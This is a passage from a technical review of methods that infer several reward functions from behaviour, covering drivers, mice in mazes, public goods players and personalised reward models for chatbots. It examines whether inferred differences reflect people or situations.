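If three trips belong to a "fast" cluster with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.21, the cluster's new share is their average, 0.70. When the program refits the cluster's reward, the third trip counts about a fifth as much as the first. The program then recalculates the probabilities with the new rewards and repeats these steps until the probabilities stabilize.

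Clustering usually assigns each long trajectory to a single cluster with near certainty. As in the experiments that sorted people by theory of risk, this certainty depends on the amount of data and on the assumption that one reward applied throughout the trajectory.

One test used 12 trajectories on the puddle grid from two imaginary experts. Five came from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of clusters, K, to five, and the program found two distinct policies and three copies. It sorted the clear trajectories correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters.

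In another test, a person drove in a highway simulator in four styles, which ranged from safe (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) to "nasty" (hitting every car, with no concern for staying on the road). The program was then given a new stretch of driving in one of these styles. It used the clusters to estimate how probable each reward was, averaged the rewards weighted by those probabilities, and chose actions to suit the average. These actions scored higher than those of a program that assumed one expert had done all the driving, and those of a program that used only the new stretch.

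Babeş-Vroman and colleagues call the four styles "experts", but one person produced them all by playing different parts, so the clusters correspond to situations. Their opening example is also about one driver, who drives safely to the store one day and rushes to work on another. But they also propose using the method in surveillance to classify people as normal or threatening, where a user would naturally treat a cluster as a fact about the person. The formulas are the same for both purposes because they don't represent who gave a demonstration or in what circumstances. In *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) acknowledge that the demonstrations in their model may come from one expert attempting different tasks or from different experts attempting the same task.

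Later versions removed the need to choose K in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a Dirichlet process, which lets the number of clusters grow with the data. Bighashdel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also inferred the number of clusters. In their model, all clusters share one neural network that describes the states, and each cluster has its own network that turns the description into a reward. Neither change helps determine whether a cluster is a kind of person or a kind of occasion.

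### Two drivers with the same two habits

Suppose Carla and Dan each record 20 trips, 10 on weekdays and 10 at weekends. Both drive fast on weekdays and gently at weekends. An analyst runs the clustering algorithm on the 40 trips without names or dates and finds two clusters, one with a high reward for speed and one with a high reward for smooth driving. The clusters correspond to weekdays and weekends, but the analyst could mistake them for a fast driver and a gentle one. The analyst can check by using the original records to count the trips in each cluster by driver and by day.

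| | Carla | Dan | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cluster | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Gentle cluster | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The two clusters reflect differences between situations, because the day perfectly predicts which cluster a drive belongs to. Knowing the driver doesn't help, since each driver supplied half of each cluster.

Separate counts for driver and day can miss an interaction between person and context. If Carla drives fast only on weekdays and Dan only at weekends, every number in the table is 10, and neither the driver nor the day seems to matter. To detect the interaction, the analyst has to count each combination of driver and day.

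| Trips in the fast cluster | Carla, weekday | Carla, weekend | Dan, weekday | Dan, weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast on weekdays only | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Carla always fast, Dan never | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Carla fast on weekdays, Dan at weekends | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Carla always fast, Dan on weekdays only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
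| Records of Carla on weekdays and Dan at weekends only | 20 of 20 | no trips | no trips | 0 of 20 |

The first three pairs of drivers all produce 20 fast trips and 20 gentle ones, so the algorithm returns the same two clusters for each pair. Only the count of each cluster's trips by driver and day distinguishes the pairs. When some trips' cluster assignments are uncertain, the analyst can add up the probabilities z_ij in each cell instead of counting whole trips.

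If the records cover Carla only on weekdays and Dan only at weekends, the clusters match both the driver and the day perfectly. Both drivers might drive fast only on weekdays, or Carla might always drive fast and Dan never, or Carla might always drive fast and Dan only on weekdays. Another thousand trips of the same kind would fit all three descriptions equally well. A few weekend trips by Carla and weekday trips by Dan would distinguish between the three.

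The analyst could also use the drivers' names from the start by joining each driver's trips into one long trajectory, so that each driver gets a single label. This works well if Carla always drives fast and Dan never does. But if both drive fast on some trips and not on others, the program fits a compromise reward that describes none of the trips.

Even a complete table doesn't show why the day matters. Dan may drive gently at weekends because his children are in the car, in which case he will also drive gently on a weekday school run. Or the traffic may be different. A driver who always wants to go as fast as the traffic safely allows will be slower when the roads are crowded, and if the states in the data leave out the traffic, the algorithm may fit a second reward function to account for the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning can separate a change in reward from a change in circumstances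 only if the states describe the circumstances well enough.

### Labels for people, trajectories and time steps

Methods that infer several reward functions differ in what they label, and a label's name can suggest more than the data support. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses the expectation–maximisation algorithm to sort students into subtypes from records of their learning behaviour. If each student supplies only one trajectory, a label for the trajectory is also a label for the student, and the analyst cannot tell whether it reflects the kind of student or the kind of day the student was having.

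Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe their problem as learning from several experts with different intentions, but their method also labels trajectories. A neural network represents each trajectory as a point, placing trajectories with similar behaviour close together. The program then groups neighbouring points, with no preset number of groups, and fits one reward to each group. In their experiments, the method sorted behaviour and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier method that needs the number of groups in advance. But because it groups trajectories by behaviour before considering rewards, it could put two trips by the same driver with the same reward in different groups if one was in heavy traffic.

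Some methods let the reward change within a trajectory. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward for being in place s at time t as

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each u_k is a "goal map" that gives every place a reward, for example a high reward at a water spout and a low one elsewhere. The weight α_{k,t} is how much that goal counts at time t. The weights change in small random steps over time, so the reward changes gradually.

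Other researchers assume that the reward switches abruptly, and they label each time step with the reward that applies. If the labels were independent, this would be the choice-level mixture described earlier. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) links the labels in a Markov chain, where the probability of the next label depends only on the current one. An animal looking for water at one step will then usually still be looking for it at the next.

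*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, which extends this model in two ways. The probability of switching also depends on where the animal is, so an animal that has just drunk can become more likely to switch to another goal. The reward can depend on the last few places the animal visited, so the same place can be worth more on one visit than on another.

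### Using the situation as an input

If the records describe the situation, a context-conditional method can use that description directly. The simplest one fits a separate reward function for each recorded situation. For the drivers, it would fit one for weekdays and one for weekends, without allowing for differences between Carla and Dan.

A more flexible approach lets the situation decide how probable each reward is. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the fixed share ρ_j of the clustering algorithm with the output of a small neural network. At each step the network reads a recorded observation c_t, combines it with a memory of earlier observations, and gives each reward k a weight f_k(c_t). The probability that reward k applies at that step is

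$$z_{tk} = \frac{f_k(c_t)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_l f_l(c_t)\, \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A reward is therefore probable if it both suits the situation and explains the action. The program alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the network and the rewards.

Memory helps when the relevant situation builds up over time. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for a goal but becomes frustrated when it hits barriers. Each hit raises its probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The network's estimates followed the rising frustration, although the data did not record it. Zhu and colleagues' Markov chain model predicted the agent's actions nearly as well, but recovered its rewards somewhat less accurately once the agent had given up.

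The observation in this model can contain any information available at the time, so an analyst could include the driver's name as well as the day. The network could then learn that Carla always drives fast and that Dan drives fast only on weekdays. Alternatively, the reward weights could have the same person, context and interaction terms as the tastes described earlier. Separating these terms would again require trips by the same people in several contexts. With either approach, the records may still leave out what matters about the day.

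### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of the evidence on switching rewards comes from one experiment with mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each mouse seven hours overnight to explore a branching maze with 127 nodes, undisturbed and in the dark. Ten thirsty mice could drink from a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not deprived of water, and their maze had no port. Several research groups have since fitted models to these records.

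| Analysis | Trajectories | Rewards found |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues, thirsty mice | 200 short ones | water, home |
| Ashwood and colleagues, other mice | 207 short ones | home, exploration |
| Ke and colleagues, thirsty mice | 238 of 500 steps each | water, home, exploration |
| Sheng and colleagues, thirsty mice | the same 238 | water, home, exploration |

Ashwood and colleagues found that the thirsty mice valued the water port most when they entered the maze, and that the way home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other mice first preferred to leave home and explore, and later to return. In both groups, models with a reward that changed over time predicted held-out trajectories much better than models with a fixed one.

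Like the records of Carla on weekdays and Dan at weekends, the mouse data cover each individual in only one situation, thirsty or not, so they can't show how much any mouse changes when it becomes thirsty. The groups also differed in whether the maze contained water, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference between them to thirst.

The change during a trip occurs within animals, but the model estimates only its average across the group. All trips in a group share the same weights α_{k,t}, with no term for the individual mouse. Ashwood and colleagues first used a clustering program to select similar trips, which may have removed some differences between animals. The average can also hide the form of the change. If some mice switched suddenly from water to home after three seconds and others after nine, the shared weight would still decline gradually. Zhu and colleagues tested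 their model on several sets of animal data and concluded that abrupt switches describe changes of intention better than smooth variation does.

Ke and colleagues analysed much longer stretches of the thirsty mice's behaviour. In their model, a mouse in the exploring mode received a reward of 0.7 for arriving at the water port and, once there, 1.0 for leaving or 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. The port gave no more water for 90 seconds after a drink, and the states in the model did not include that delay. A mouse with an unchanging taste for water would also leave a port that had stopped giving it, so the apparent effect of the mouse's recent past on its preference may come from its circumstances rather than from a change in what it wants.

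Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, using 159 trajectories of 300 behaviours each, such as sniffing and grooming. They fitted five modes. Two of these strongly favoured pausing, and both became more common over time, consistent with earlier reports that the mice slow down. In two other modes, the inferred rewards correlated with measured changes in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, at 0.40 and 0.48. Because dopamine was measured independently of the model, these correlations are modest evidence that some of the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal.

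The number of rewards is less certain than names like "water" and "home" make it seem. Ashwood and colleagues found that a third goal map for the thirsty mice only repeated the water map. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes and judged three the best. Sheng and colleagues measured the average log-likelihood per step on test data, where values closer to zero are better. It kept improving as they added rewards, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three partly because they could interpret them as water, home and exploration, and partly to allow comparison with SWIRL.

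SWIRL scored worse on the same data (−0.73), but the newer model may have had an unfair advantage. At each step, Sheng and colleagues gave their network an observation that included the action the mouse took at that step. If the test score used the resulting weights, the network's input already contained the action it was helping to predict, much like the trip-by-trip tastes inferred from the Basel travel diaries. More rewards would then give the network more ways to use this information, which could explain part of the steady improvement. A fairer test would give the network earlier actions but not the current one.

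The same model also divided recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm into four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. This is good evidence that labels can change within a trajectory, but since any operator would go through these phases, it doesn't show whether operators differ in taste.

None of these labyrinth models gives each mouse its own rewards. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the detailed pattern of decisions at junctions was surprisingly consistent across mice, with parameters differing by only a few percent, which is some justification for pooling the animals. But mice that make similar turns may still differ in how much they want water. Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues tested their models on a fifth of the trajectories rather than on new mice, so the results don't show how well the rewards would transfer to another animal.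 Counting how often each mouse was in each mode during each hour of the night would give a table like the one for the two drivers.

Changes over longer periods may also reflect learning. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, fitted models to mice catching crickets and to mice learning their way through a labyrinth with cues. The hunting mice switched between a few objectives within a single trial, while the labyrinth mice's rewards changed gradually as they learned. A label that changes every few seconds would suit the hunting mice, but the labyrinth mice need a model whose reward can drift from one session to the next.

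### People who keep switching

An analyst can also label each person and, separately, each of that person's decisions. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, the players in a group receive money and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot pays out equally to everyone, so the group does best if all contribute, but each player earns more by keeping the money.

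The researchers first grouped people by the shape of their contributions over time. Their measure of similarity stretches and compresses time, so two people can count as alike even if one's contributions collapse in round 4 and the other's in round 8. Within each group, they then fitted the Markov chain model from Zhu and colleagues, with a cooperative intention and a selfish one. They classed about 21% of people as Switchers, who often reversed their intention. Earlier studies had left between 18.5% and 32% of behaviour in residual categories such as "confused" or "other".

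If this interpretation is right, people differ in how changeable they are, as they did in the diary studies of everyday behaviour. This matters to the other players because a Switcher who stops contributing may soon start again, and Hausladen and colleagues suggest that patience can keep cooperation going. But someone who contributes at random will also seem to change intention often. A real intention should last at least a few rounds, so a Switcher's most recent choices should predict the next one better than that person's average does.

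A person's label may also partly reflect how the other players behaved. Hausladen and colleagues sorted people by two series of numbers, their own contributions and the average contribution of the rest of their group. Two people who follow the same rule could therefore get different labels if one had erratic partners. Having the same people play again with new, randomly assigned partners would show whether the label stays with the person or changes with the group.

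## Reward models that vary by person or by prompt

People who label chatbot answers usually leave less information behind than drivers or mice do. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks one of the answers. To train a reward model on such choices, developers start from a language model that can already represent text. It turns each prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a reward r(x, y). Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

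$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_r) - r(x,\,y_c)}\big)$$

where y_c is the answer the labeller chose and y_r the one the labeller rejected. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2.

This standard model takes the prompt as an input, so it can learn that people want short answers to coding questions and long ones to essay questions. But it has no input for who is asking. Researchers have extended it by letting the reward, or the weights on several rewards, depend on the person, the prompt or both.

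Two test cases show how these designs differ. In one, Ben has used the chatbot only at work and now asks his first study question. In the other, a new user, Eva, asks a work question of a kind the system has received thousands of times.

### Rewards for groups and for individual users

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that labellers belong to groups with different preferences. If a developer fits one reward to everybody, they prove, its parameters must differ from those of group u by at least

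$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

where η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinct its preferences are, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features. With two groups that supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, this minimum error is four times as large for the smaller group. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. A language model trained on one reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

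To remedy this, they fit several reward functions by expectation–maximisation, the method that sorted the drivers' trips. They then train a single language model on an objective that, as *MPO* (2025) explains, prioritises the reward on which the model does worst. This protects minorities, but everyone still gets the same chatbot. The group in the proof is a hidden variable, so it could equally be a situation, as could the hidden context in distributional preference learning. Chakraborty and colleagues defined the two groups in the film experiment themselves and did not test new users or new situations. The experiment therefore shows how using a single reward affects a minority, but not whether real disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

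A chatbot that adapts to each user needs a reward for each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use one network to compress a user's earlier comparisons into a short code, and a second network to compute the reward from the answer and the code. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain that noise in the codes helps the second network produce meaningful rewards across the whole range of codes, including those of new users. They also argue that such methods need a lot of data from each user and don't work well for new users who have given little feedback.

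LoRe is their simpler alternative. All users share a set of B basis rewards, R_1 to R_B, and each user i has a fixed weight for each one:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x, y)$$

Each user's weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Training fits the basis rewards and all users' weights together. It averages the loss within each user, so people who label more don't count for more. For a new user, the program keeps the basis rewards fixed and estimates only the weights. With five basis rewards, only four weights are free, so a few comparisons may be enough.

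Suppose the basis has two rewards. On every prompt, the first scores the long answer 2 points lower than the short one, and the second scores it 2 points higher. Ana's weights are 1 and 0. If Ben supplies equal numbers of comparisons from work and from studying, the best weights for him are ½ and ½. LoRe then treats him as indifferent between long and short answers in both situations, as does a model that conditions only on the person.

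However, the basis rewards depend on the prompt. A third one could score short answers higher for work questions and long answers higher for study questions, and Ben could put all his weight on it. A fixed vector can therefore represent a lasting if–then rule, provided that the prompt reveals the situation and enough training users follow the rule for the basis to include it. If Ben asks the same question in the same words at his desk and at home, the model cannot distinguish the two occasions and goes back to the average.

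Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts the choices of users left out of training better than earlier methods do. It relies on a few of each user's own comparisons to make these predictions, so the gain is evidence of differences between people. It is less clear how long those differences last, especially if a person's example and test comparisons come from one sitting. Bose and colleagues also want the method to handle new prompts from known users, but a new prompt can still belong to a familiar situation.

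### Reading a user's earlier choices

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can often pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this ability to infer a person's reward. The network reads N of the person's comparisons and predicts the next one. Each comparison l enters as the difference d_l between the features of the two answers, with z_l = 1 if the person chose the second answer and −1 otherwise. For their theory, they use a simplified transformer that predicts the choice on a new pair q with the formula

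$$P(z_q = 1) = \sigma\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\, d_l\Big)'\, U\, d_q\Big)$$

The matrix U comes from training on other people's data and stays fixed, so the average inside the brackets contains everything the formula uses about the new person.

Sun and colleagues prove that this predictor can remain wrong about some new people however many comparisons it receives. To see why, suppose there is one feature and the feature difference is always 1. People in the training data give the second answer a reward advantage of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time and z averages 0.46. Training therefore sets U to 2.16, which turns 0.46 back into 1. A new person who gives the second answer a reward advantage of 4 chooses it 98% of the time, so z averages 0.96. Multiplying by 2.16 gives 2.1, so the model predicts 89% instead of 98%. With several features, this error can also change which answer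 the model predicts the person will prefer.

They conclude that binary choices alone are not enough for adapting to unseen people, even with expressive transformers. The proof supports a narrower claim, because the failure it shows comes from the fixed linear formula. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the new person's choices would recover the advantage of 4 from the 98%. LoRe estimates a new user's weights this way.

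Sun and colleagues address this by recording how long people take to choose. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, so strong preferences produce quick choices. Under this model, the reward difference is half the average of z, divided by the average response time. In the example, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 units, and the formula gives the correct differences of 1 and 4. Both averages are calculated over several people who share a reward function, so using the method requires knowing which people share one. Pausing to read a long answer would also make a labeller's preference seem weak.

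The tests used simulated people and 42 participants who had each answered 60 to 200 questions about food. Each option in the food study was an even chance of getting one of two items. In the simulation, a version of GPT-2 without response times correctly predicted 93% of choices for the kinds of people it had trained on and 69% for a new kind. With response times, it predicted 91% and 88%. For held-out participants in the food study, accuracy after 16 example choices was 63% without response times and 71% with them.

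Both tests used new people in a familiar kind of choice, so they are evidence of adaptation to differences between people. The food study is a limited test of this because its inputs were each participant's own ratings of the items, which already contained most of the difference between someone who likes crisps and someone who likes fruit. The network had to learn only how people turned their ratings into risky choices.

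### Letting the prompt set the weights

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, also use several reward functions, but the prompt determines how much each one counts:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\; \sigma\big(r_k(x, y_c) - r_k(x, y_r)\big)$$

A small network, the gate, outputs the weights f_k(x), which add up to one. This is a choice-level mixture in which the probability of each type depends on the prompt but not on the labeller.

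Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model leaves an error that grows with the differences between groups. A mixture of reward models reduces this error only to the extent that its input reveals which group a person belongs to. If half the people who send a prompt want a long answer and half want a short one, a gate that gives each reward a weight of ½ predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers the long answer, as a single model would.

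A second stage therefore adds a description of what the user wants, such as a request for humour. For each labelled example, the program multiplies each reward's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ controls the size of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two rewards start with equal weights, and one gave the observed choice a probability of 90% while the other gave it 10%. With τ equal to 1, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The gate then learns to produce these weights from the prompt and the description. Shen and colleagues used 50 examples for each criterion.

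The experiments used answers rated on 14 criteria, including verbosity, scientific rigour and humour. Five of the criteria come from the HelpSteer2 dataset and nine from the RPR dataset. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons and mixed them together, so the same two answers can appear twice with opposite labels. They also trained on preference-700K, a larger collection of comparisons from several sources.

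| Training data and test data | One reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR, RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2, RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K, RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

In the second row, MiCRo is 16 percentage points better than one reward, but a mixture with fixed weights achieves 12 of those points, so the effect of letting the weights vary is closer to the remaining four. The first two rows use new examples of familiar criteria. The last two, which Shen and colleagues call the unseen user setting, use test criteria from a different dataset. These "users" are written criteria rather than identified people, so the gain is evidence that the gate can adapt to a recorded context, but not that it would suit a new person. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets contain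 the information needed to test personalisation thoroughly.

The criteria came with the datasets, whereas chatbot users write their own prompts. Suppose every user has a lasting taste that doesn't depend on the prompt. Type k makes up a share π_k of users and sends a fraction q_k(x) of its prompts on subject x. If all types send equally many prompts, the best gate is

$$f_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, q_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, q_j(x)}$$

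which is the share of type k among the people who send prompts on that subject. Let half the users want short answers and half long ones. Those who want short answers send 80% of their prompts about code and 20% about essays, and the others do the reverse. The gate gives the reward for brevity a weight of 0.8 on code and 0.2 on essays, although nobody's taste changes between the two.

World D, where each type asked about only one subject, was the extreme case of this. As before, assigning prompts at random fixes the problem, because it makes q_k(x) equal for all types. The gate then gives every prompt the weights π_k, unless people's preferences themselves change with the subject.

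### Describing the user

A model can take a description of the user as an input alongside the prompt. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as

$$r(u, x, y) = u'\,\Theta\,\phi(x, y)$$

Here u lists characteristics of the user, such as age and education, and φ(x, y) lists features of the prompt and answer. The formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of u and φ. Each entry of the matrix Θ measures how much one characteristic of the user changes the value of one feature. In the paper's example, a five-year-old and a scientifically minded adult both ask what a star is, and the entry for age and complexity lets the model give a higher score to a simpler explanation for the child.

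With 20 user characteristics and 29 features, Θ has 580 entries. Lee and colleagues assume Θ has low rank, so user characteristics affect tastes through only a few combinations. At rank 3, two smaller matrices with 147 entries in total can replace Θ. The model then resembles LoRe with three basis rewards, except that it calculates the weights from the user's description instead of estimating them from that user's choices.

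It is also less flexible than it looks. If u contains one entry for being Ben and another for studying, their effects add up, so studying shifts Ben's taste for long answers exactly as much as Ana's. The developer can represent an interaction between person and context by adding an entry for "Ben while studying". Alternatively, if the prompt reveals the situation, φ can include a separate feature for long answers to study questions, and Θ can give that feature a different value for each user.

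Lee and colleagues calculate a range of plausible parameters and pick the policy, or rule for choosing answers, whose worst-case expected reward within that range is highest. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, this policy came closer to the best achievable reward than two methods that ignored the low rank. Its advantage shrank as the true rank rose from 1 to 5.

It also did better on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with 9,402 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Each prompt has answers from eight language models, and ten reward models score every answer. Lee and colleagues used the scores as features, drew the user characteristics at random, and generated the choices from a low-rank reward. The simulations tested the policy on new users and prompts, and the benchmark on new prompts, but the bilinear formula generated the preferences in both. The gains show that the method works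 when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence of either kind of variation in real people.

### A random strength for each comparison

Developers can also train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation uses the chatbot's own probabilities as the reward, which for each answer is the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability before preference training. The method multiplies the reward difference Δr between the chosen and rejected answers by a fixed number β, which sets how sharply people distinguish between answers. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace β with a random coefficient, as in mixed logit, and minimise

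$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\Big]$$

Imai and colleagues describe β as "rater-specific", but the MixDPO formula averages over β separately for every comparison and has no index for the annotator. MixDPO is therefore a choice-level mixture, and the spread of β that it learns could come from people, prompts or occasions. In the experiments by Imai and colleagues, β varied less in a dataset from Anthropic than in PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections designed to capture diverse values. The Anthropic data came from about 115 annotators, PRISM from more than 1,500, and Community Alignment from 3,196 before filtering out non-English comparisons. But the two larger collections also deliberately included disputed and value-laden prompts, so one cannot tell from the variance of β whether the difference in annotators or in prompts mattered.

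The coefficient is always positive, so it changes the strength of a preference but never its direction, like the reliability number for each annotator described earlier. Imai and colleagues accept this limit and say they are studying disagreement about how strongly to respond to a shared idea of quality.

The measure was how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. On PRISM, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rate rose from 51.1% with a fixed β to 62.3% with a gamma distribution for β. A fuller set of results in the paper's appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0%, about half the gain. On the Anthropic data, the gamma distribution lowered the rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while a lognormal distribution raised it to 71.7%.

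The test prompts were 425 random held-out examples from each dataset. Imai and colleagues do not report separating them by annotator or by kind of prompt, so the results do not show whether the gains extend to new users or new contexts. They also found that MixDPO increased the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers for PRISM annotators of different ages, education levels and other characteristics, and for different styles of conversation. This could reflect better learning of each group's preferences, or the gap could have grown for everyone only because averaging over β flattens the choice curve, so that predicting the same probability requires a larger gap.

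### Ben's first study question

The designs use different information to answer Ben's first study question and Eva's first work question.

| What the reward depends on | Ben, first study question | Eva, first work question |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with one policy for all users | What suits study prompts in general | What suits work prompts in general |
| The prompt and fixed user weights | Ben's weights from work | A few of Eva's own choices |
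| The prompt and example choices | Ben's choices at work | A few of Eva's own choices |
| A gate that reads the prompt | People who send study prompts | People who send work prompts |
| The prompt and a description of the user | People who resemble Ben | People who resemble Eva |

MaxMin-RLHF and MixDPO both belong in the first row. If people mostly agree about answers at work, as Ana and Ben do, both methods will do well for Eva, and so will a gate. None of these needs any information about her. If tastes at work differ, LoRe, variational preference learning and in-context adaptation can use her first few choices, and the bilinear model can use her description before she has made any choices.

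Ben's preferences are harder to learn because all his prompts are work questions. LoRe's first basis reward always favours short answers, and its third favours them only for work questions, so the two are identical on every prompt he has sent. Any division of his weight between them fits his comparisons equally well. If s is the weight on the third, the model gives a long answer to a study question an advantage of −2 + 4s, which can be anything from −2 to 2. Another thousand comparisons from work would leave s undetermined, so the answers Ben gets to study questions will depend on the program's starting values or an added assumption.

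The networks that take Ben's earlier choices as input have the same difficulty, because those choices all come from work. Their one advantage is that a developer can change the examples without retraining. After two or three study questions, the system could give the network only Ben's choices from that evening. The network would then adapt to what he wants while studying, though it might also adapt to a passing mood.

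The bilinear model can use what it has learned from other people. If Ben's description says he is a student, and other students want long answers to study questions, the model will correctly predict that he does too before he has made any choices in that situation. It will make the same prediction for a student with Ana's tastes. A prompt gate bases a similar prediction on a larger group, everyone who sends study questions, and cannot correct it if Ben differs from that group.

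A developer could test how well a model handles Ben's case with data from people who made comparisons both at work and while studying. The developer would hide all the study comparisons of some users, train on the rest, and predict the hidden choices. Other users' study comparisons have to stay in the training data so that the model has examples of that situation. A model given both the user and the prompt should predict the hidden choices better than a model given only the prompt. If it doesn't, those users' work comparisons didn't help it predict what they want when they study.

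## Repeated ratings in language-model feedback data

Three public datasets used to study human feedback identify their annotators, but their creators describe no plan to have annotators rate the same item more than once, so the data are poorly suited to separating changes in taste from noise.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone and gave two answers at every turn. The task took 70 minutes on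 average.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In 2,582 cases, at least ten people judged the same answers to the same prompt. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any answers.

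| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Answers, scored 1 to 100 | Which answer they preferred | Harmfulness of prompts, 0 to 100 |
| Annotator identity | Yes, with a detailed profile | Yes | Yes, with personal traits |
| Judgements per person | About 50 | About 70 on average | Nearly all the prompts |
| Source of the prompts | The participants | Researchers, at least for the shared sets | Researchers |
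| Planned repeats | None, though some occur | None listed | None |

Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. On most prompts, one answer leaned towards a certain value (for example, tradition), one leaned towards its opposite, and one was balanced. The researchers scored these choices 0, 1 and 0.5, averaged each person's scores, and found that the averages varied widely within every country.

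Averages over so few choices exaggerate the differences between people. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two main value dimensions, about seven choices went into each average. Even if everyone had picked among the three answers at random, a quarter of people would have averaged above 0.7 or below 0.3. Splitting each person's choices in half and correlating the two averages across people would show how much of the spread reflects a consistent preference.

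### Splitting the weights

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a personal reward predicts a user's choices better than a shared one. They started from LoRe, which gives each user fixed weights on a set of shared basis rewards, and split those weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)'\,V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

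Here e(x, y) is the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and answer. Each column of V turns that list into one basis reward. All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. These two terms correspond to the population mean and the person term in the earlier five-term breakdown. Unlike in LoRe, a user's weights can be negative, so one user can penalise what another rewards.

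Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward for the whole population. If the personal terms capture lasting differences between people in the answers they prefer, removing them should make the model worse at predicting held-out choices.

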